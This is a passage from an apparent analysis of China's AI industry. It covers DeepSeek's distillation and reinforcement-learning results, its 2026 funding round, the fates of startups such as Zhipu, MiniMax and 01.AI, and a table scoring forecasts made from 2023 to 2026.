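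DeepSeek's research shows why distillation is tempting. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on the maths competition when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and about 73% when DeepSeek trained it on answers from R1 instead. But R1-Zero learned to reason by having its own answers checked, without a teacher model, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek did acknowledge that the web pages used to pretrain V3, R1-Zero's base model, included answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero wasn't completely independent of them.

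If American companies managed to stop distillation, a company that relied mainly on it would fall behind, while one that could do its own reinforcement learning would lose some time. The public evidence indicates that DeepSeek is in the second group, but there is little evidence about the other five.

### What became of the startups of 2023

In June 2023 Lin Zhijia reported a view that Chinese language models existed only at launch events and were not ready for sale. Two of their developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Osawa's *Five Startups Vying to Be the OpenAI of China* had earlier listed MiniMax as a contender. Zhou Chunmei (周春媚) of the *Securities Times* counted Zhipu and MiniMax among the "big five" of Chinese language models, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun. Four of the five had passed 100 billion yuan in value.

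Liang Wenfeng had long refused to meet investors because he thought venture capital would distort DeepSeek's decisions, Zhou reported, but in April 2026 news broke that he was raising outside money. One person offered 500,000 yuan for an introduction. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took the final terms from a filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, of which Liang committed some 20 billion, according to the data company Sacra. Most investors had to accept a five-year ban on selling their stakes.

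The Information reported that DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July. The valuation was more than 700 times that, so investors were paying for what DeepSeek might become. Zhou compared the big five with SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, the "four little dragons" of an earlier Chinese AI boom, which had lost their prominence by the time ChatGPT appeared.

Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, by contrast, gave up training the largest models in January 2025 and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba. A month earlier, Lee had said that good models had become cheap enough for applications to flourish, and that his company refused to spend money on unprofitable traffic (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). 01.AI had shown that a startup could build a strong model, but not that a startup could afford to keep doing so. Baichuan, another prominent startup of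 2023, narrowed its work to medicine.

Wang Huiwen's startup had the shortest independent life. Liu Yanqiu (刘燕秋) reported in *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* ("Can ChatGPT bring technology investing back from the dead?") that investors had pledged more than $300 million early in 2023 without knowing what share of the company they would get. One investor compared pledging to taking a number in a queue. Meituan, which bought the startup, released its own open-weight models in 2025.

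Zhipu survived partly by dropping its first product idea. Tang recalled at AGI-Next that the company had rushed to launch a chatbot in 2023 and found a dozen rivals and fewer users than expected. It had thought chat might replace search, but Google rebuilt its search engine around AI instead. At the beginning of 2025, Zhipu chose to focus on coding.

In 2023, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang disagreed over whether general models would absorb specialised products. Tang largely sided with Zhang, and thought an application company had perhaps six months to get ahead. Yao gave Li Hang some support, since he thought coding tools for businesses still needed a lot of software around the model to supply it with the right context.

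### Scoring the forecasts

Some forecasts from 2023 and several later ones by Li and his team are specific enough to score. At AGI-Next, Li said AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were expected to do one to two weeks of human work by 2026. In November, METR found that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.

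| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek's model will overtake ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English by 24 October (Liu Qingfeng) | May 2023 | iFlytek declared success on the day, but against the older GPT-3.5 | Too vague |
| Large Chinese companies and startups will both have their own language models by 2024 (Liang) | May 2023 | Both did | Right |
| Chat may replace search (Zhipu, as Tang recalled) | 2023 | Google added AI to its search engine and kept its place | Wrong so far |
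| General models may displace specialised products (Zhang Hongjiang) | 2023 | They absorbed simple products, while some coding tools prospered | Too vague |
| OpenAI and Anthropic will both use self-play reinforcement learning (Shixiang) | 2024 | Reinforcement learning spread widely, mostly without self-play | Mostly right |
| Claude 3.5 Opus will be a critical event (Shixiang) | 2024 | Anthropic never released it | Wrong |
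| Pretraining may be reaching a limit, and reinforcement learning will take over (Li) | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning spread, but pretraining sped up in 2026 | Half right |
| Agents will do one to two weeks of human work (Li, reporting others' expectations) | January 2026 | About three and a half days by METR's measure | Short so far |
| Zhipu and Qwen will have their own "Claude moments" in 2026 (Li) | January 2026 | Li set no test for such a moment | Too vague |
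| A Chinese company has a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years (Lin Junyang) | January 2026 | The period ends between 2029 and 2031 | Too early |
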